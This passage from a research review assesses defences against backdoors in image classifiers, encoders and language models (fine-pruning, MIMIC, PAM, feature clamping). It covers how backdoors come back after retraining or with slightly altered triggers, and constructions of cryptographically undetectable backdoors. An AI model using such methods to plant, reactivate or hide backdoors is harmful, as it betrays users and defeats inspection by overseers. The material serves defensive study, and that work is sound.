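| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR |
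|---|---|---|
| Released | 2.09% | 0.01% |
| Released, then pruned | 3.15% | 0.16% |
| Fine-tuned without pruning | 92.87% | 87.05% |
| Pruned, then fine-tuned | 92.22% | 60.46% |
| Fine-tuned, then pruned | 61.69% | 20.13% |
| Fine-tuned, pruned, then fine-tuned again | 92.38% | 47.63% |

After pruning alone, the attack success rate (ASR) was 20.13%, but the model also misclassified nearly four in ten clean images. It may have missed the trigger for the same reason that it missed ordinary features. Further training on clean images restored the accuracy and raised the ASR to 47.63%. Fine-pruning has always included this training, so the higher figure is the result of the full defence.

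Pruning the released model before fine-tuning left a higher attack success rate (60.46%) than pruning after fine-tuning (47.63%). But the uncertainty is about 15 points either way for the first figure and 9 for the second, so the results don't establish which order is better. Some of the drop from 87.05% to 47.63% may also come from the extra training. Jin and colleagues don't report what the same training does to an unpruned model, so this can't be ruled out. Removing more channels might weaken the backdoor further, but the pruning they did had already lowered accuracy by 31 points before retraining.

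The ASR also rebounded after MIMIC, a defence based on distillation. MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a reference encoder by producing the same features and responding to the same parts of each image. It gives more weight to layers that carry more information about the final features. Jin and colleagues tried it with a clean reference and with a pruned one, presumably because some users have no clean encoder.

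| Model before MIMIC | Reference | ASR after MIMIC | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Clean | 0.33% | 19.93% |
| Released | Pruned | 3.80% | 47.49% |
| Fine-tuned | Clean | 0.33% | 6.70% |
| Fine-tuned | Pruned | 2.89% | 25.06% |

For the released model, the low ASR after MIMIC is no evidence that the defence worked, since the ASR was already 0.01% before it. For the fine-tuned model, MIMIC came closest to removing the backdoor when it had a clean encoder as a reference. The ASR in that row is 6.70%, with an uncertainty of 5.48 points, and a clean model would score roughly 2.2%, so there may have been no backdoor left. But a user who has a clean encoder could use it instead.

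A third defence, MARTINI, reconstructs triggers and trains the model to ignore them. It lowered clean accuracy from 92.21% to 61.97% without lowering the attack success rate, which was still 81.50% after further clean training.

### Relearning from a few poisoned images

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) measured how quickly backdoors return to image classifiers after five defences. Only one, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), prunes the model, removing neurons that are easy to disturb. The other four fine-tune it, and one of these, BTI-DBF, reconstructs the trigger first.

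They then trained each defended model for five epochs on 1,000 images from CIFAR10, one to ten of them poisoned. The number of poisoned images had to be small because ten BadNets examples were enough to teach the backdoor to a clean model. For comparison, they used "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and trains the model on triggered images with correct labels.

The table gives the ASR for a ResNet-18 before and after this retraining. The SSBA attack uses a different faint trigger for each image. The last row is for Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), the remedy Min and colleagues propose.

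| Model | BadNets | Blended | SSBA | Correctly labelled poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1% → 100% | 0.0% → 99.8% | 2.5% → 68.6% | 2.6% → 100% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| PAM | 1.1% → 3.9% | 1.7% → 2.7% | 1.2% → 3.3% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

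Right after pruning with ANP, a model looked about as safe as one that never had a backdoor. But a single poisoned image among the 1,000 raised its ASR on Blended to 54.9%, compared with 8.1% for the clean model. This is strong evidence that pruning left part of the backdoor behind. The researchers had favoured ANP by trying several cut-offs and reporting the best result, which can only be identified with the trigger.

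To reactivate the backdoor, someone has to get matching poisoned examples into the user's later training data, so the result doesn't show that the pruned model is dangerous as it stands. A publisher may be unable to do this, but an attacker who can poison data on the public web might, particularly if one image is enough.

To explain the difference between the defences, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, with those of the defended one, W₁:

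(1 − t)W₀ + tW₁.

With most defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it was still at most 2% at that point, and it rose only when their share passed about 80%. The ordinary defences had apparently changed the weights only until the trigger stopped working, so the weights were still close to ones where it worked.

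PAM tries to move the model further away. It trains on clean images and on correctly labelled images with a reconstructed trigger, but computes each gradient at

W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖,

where W is the current set of weights. This is a point at distance ρ from W in the direction of the backdoored model. The trigger works better there, so the gradient pushes against it harder, and the defender applies the resulting update to W. Training therefore continues after the trigger has stopped working at W itself.

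PAM lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points on CIFAR10 and by about 5 points on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retraining averaged 7.5%. A larger ρ reduces accuracy more, so Min and colleagues suggest setting a minimum clean accuracy and choosing ρ to meet it, which doesn't require the trigger. But PAM itself depends on a reconstructed trigger that resembles the real one. Searches for a compact trigger failed against Poison-then-Hide, so a defender can't assume that the reconstruction will succeed.

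These experiments tested classifiers repaired for their original task, so the results don't show how quickly a backdoor would return in a model that a user pruned and then adapted to a new task.

### Slightly altered triggers

An attacker can seldom retrain a user's model but can often choose its inputs. Min and colleagues therefore trained a small network to add a faint pattern to each triggered image, changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The pattern makes the defended model respond as the retrained model does to the same triggered image without the pattern. It raised the defended models' ASR by an average of 66 points, while the clean models rarely gave the attacker's answer.

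They call this a query-based attack, but to prepare the pattern the attacker must retrain a copy of the defended model, which requires its weights. A more realistic test took patterns prepared for one defence and applied them to models repaired with another. The attack success rate then averaged 32.1%.

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) looks for one change to the trigger that works on all images, limited to about 13 on the same pixel scale. An attacker who has the model's weights can find the change by following the gradient. Otherwise, they can try random changes and keep those that raise the target's score, using up to 10,000 queries per image, or prepare the change on their own defended models.

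The study tested eight defences, six that repaired image classifiers and two that repaired CLIP. None of them is a pruning method, so the study gives only indirect evidence about pruning.

On CIFAR10, the original triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 4.4% against a fine-tuning defence called FT-SAM. The altered triggers reached 96.0% when the attacker had access to the weights and 75.1% when the attacker could only query the model. The altered triggers also fooled models that had never had a backdoor, so their success rates are too high to be a measure of how much of the backdoor was left. The table gives the average ASR over the attacks and defences.

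| Network and data | Weights: clean model | Weights: defended models | Queries: clean model | Queries: defended models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR10 | 85.0% | 93.9% | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% | 14.0% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% | 50.9% | 61.8% |
| VGG, CIFAR10 | 68.8% | 85.2% | 43.6% | 51.0% |

On CIFAR10 with ResNet-18, most of the effect evidently did not come from a leftover backdoor. The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence of a leftover backdoor, since the defended models were 27 to 31 points more vulnerable than the clean model.

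Zhu and colleagues also measured the remaining backdoor inside the network. They picked the neurons whose activations the trigger changes most, the same kind of change that Iwahana and colleagues measured in language models. They then compared how those neurons respond to triggered images in the backdoored model A, the defended model D and a clean model C. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

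(S_DA − S_CA)/(S_AA − S_CA),

where S is the similarity between two models' responses. If S_AA is 1, S_CA is 0.4 and S_DA is 0.85, the layer's value is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. The clean model has a value of 0 and the backdoored model a value of 1.

Many defended models had a high coefficient despite a low attack success rate (ASR). The coefficient was especially high after FST, a defence that resets the output layer, which suggests that the earlier layers still responded to the trigger but the new output layer didn't use that response. Similarly, when someone puts a new output layer on a downloaded encoder, a low ASR on their task doesn't show that the encoder is clean, because another user's output layer might respond to the same features.

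Zhu and colleagues recommend defences that lower both the ASR and this coefficient, but a user can't calculate the coefficient without the trigger and a clean version of the model. Adding random noise to each input gives some protection against altered triggers, but it makes the model much less accurate. With the strongest noise they tried, the model repaired with FST had an accuracy of 67.2%, and the ASR was still 58.2%.

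### What backdoors change inside a language model

In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated why a defence that works on one language-model backdoor fails on another. They compared backdoors from mislabelled examples with clean-label backdoors, whose poisoned examples keep their correct labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, two defences, BEEAR and CROW, cut the average attack success rate of the mislabelled kind to 17.3% and 15.6% but left the clean-label kind at about 90%. A third, RepGuard, cut the clean-label kind to 30.6% but left the mislabelled kind at 91.7%. None of these defences prunes the model.

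The study uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. These features can be easier to interpret than neurons, because a single neuron often takes part in several unrelated computations.

Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a backdoored one on the same texts with and without the trigger. In each case they measured the margin g, which is the target's score minus the correct class's score. The part of the change that needs both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

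(g_PT − g_PC) − (g_CT − g_CC),

where the first letter stands for the poisoned or clean model and the second for triggered or clean text. For a backdoor in Gemma-2-9B with a phrase as the trigger, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, which left 18.2 for the combination.

They then sorted the features that contributed most to the change into four types. The table shows the activations of one example feature of each type, and its last two columns give the number of features of each type, combined across three triggers.

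| Feature type | Clean model, clean text | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, clean text | Poisoned model, trigger | Count, wrong labels | Count, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 91 | 38 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 42 | 33 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 32 | 74 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 15 | 35 |

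Interaction features resemble dormant neurons because they are nearly inactive until the trigger appears. They made up about half of the features in backdoors from mislabelled poison but only a fifth in clean-label backdoors, which relied more on mixed features that the model also uses for ordinary text. A defence that removes isolated features could therefore work against backdoors from mislabelled poison but fail against clean-label ones.

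This is consistent with clean-label backdoors surviving neuron pruning in image and spiking networks. But a feature usually spreads over many neurons, so removing a neuron is not the same as removing a feature. The counts also come from models before any defence was applied, so they alone don't show which features each defence changed.

A backdoor can work partly by switching off features that support the correct answer, a possibility that Liu and colleagues raised in the original paper on fine-pruning. Any method that looks for extra activity can miss this suppression.

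Zeng and colleagues used this analysis to build a defence that holds suspicious features at reference values while the model runs. It reduced the attack success rate to at most 10.8% in most tests with mislabelled poisoned examples and at most 15.4% in most clean-label tests. The defence does not change the weights, so anyone who runs the same model file without it still has the original backdoor.

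### Limits on detection

Testers can only try triggers they know or can find. Cryptographic results suggest that, for some backdoors, better search tools won't find the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) describes two ways to backdoor a model. In one, the attacker adds a digital signature check to any existing model. Roughly, the backdoor activates only if part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. The attacker can sign any input with a secret key, but nobody else can find a working trigger by querying the model. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the check.

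In the other construction, the attacker tampers with the random numbers used in training. Even someone with the weights and those random numbers can't efficiently distinguish the network from one trained honestly by the same algorithm on the same data. The proof of this depends on cryptographic assumptions and covers only simple networks with a single layer of randomly drawn weights.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to pretrained image classifiers. Its attack, Sparse Backdoor, changes the fully connected layers that follow the encoder. The attacker picks a random direction with only a few nonzero entries (at most 22 for 512 inputs) and adds varying amounts of it to the incoming weights of some neurons. These changes carry the trigger's signal from layer to layer. The attacker also adds random noise to the altered weights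 to hide the pattern.

The proof compares this model with the same classifier after adding only the noise. Telling the two apart is at least as hard as a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection, in which one must decide whether random data vary slightly more along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. The guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- No efficient algorithm solves sparse PCA detection at the sizes and signal strengths the attack uses.
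- The original classifier's scores are far enough apart that the noise alone doesn't change its answers.
- The noisy classifier counts as clean, so a detector that rejects every model with such noise would be raising false alarms.

A user with the original weights could see that somebody had changed them, although not whether the change was harmless.

On CIFAR10, Sparse Backdoor's attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three detectors did little better than guessing across nine combinations of network and dataset. But clean accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and the larger losses might make a user suspicious. The attack also seems less of a threat to someone who keeps only the encoder, because it doesn't change the encoder and a new task usually requires a new output layer. It could still matter if the user keeps some of the altered layers.

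An attacker who can only mislabel data cannot achieve this kind of undetectability. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the attacker's examples are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can train another model in the same way to recognise them. A secret key therefore cannot make the rule easy for the model to learn but hard for the defender.

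This helps only defenders who can get labelled examples of triggered inputs, and getting them is often the hardest part. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as a malicious publisher can. The result is therefore more useful when a publisher has unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

### Removal without detection

A defender might still remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. Fine-tuning weakened Sparse Backdoor in some settings but not others, and Choudhary and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning alone is unreliable.

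Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can fail completely. Suppose three identical copies of a backdoored network each output 0 or 1, and the majority decides the answer. If no copy is exactly on the border between 0 and 1, a tiny change to any one weight can't alter the result. Every gradient is then zero, so fine-tuning changes nothing. In practice, the user would notice that the model wasn't learning the new task, so this is better evidence of a theoretical limit than of a practical attack.

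In later theoretical work, Goldwasser and colleagues studied how to remove backdoors without detecting them. For example, suppose a model should return the last digit of 3x for any digit x, but a backdoor makes it return 0 for x = 7, where the right answer is 1. The user picks a random digit, say 4, and adds it to 7 to get 11, whose last digit is 1. The user then runs the model on 1 and 4 instead of 7, gets 3 and 2, and subtracts to find the correct answer, 3 − 2 = 1.

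The user doesn't need to know that 7 is the trigger. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so if triggers are rare among all possible inputs, the user will almost never use one. The method works because the correct answers follow a known rule that lets the user combine them. Nobody knows a comparable rule for sorting photographs or answering questions.
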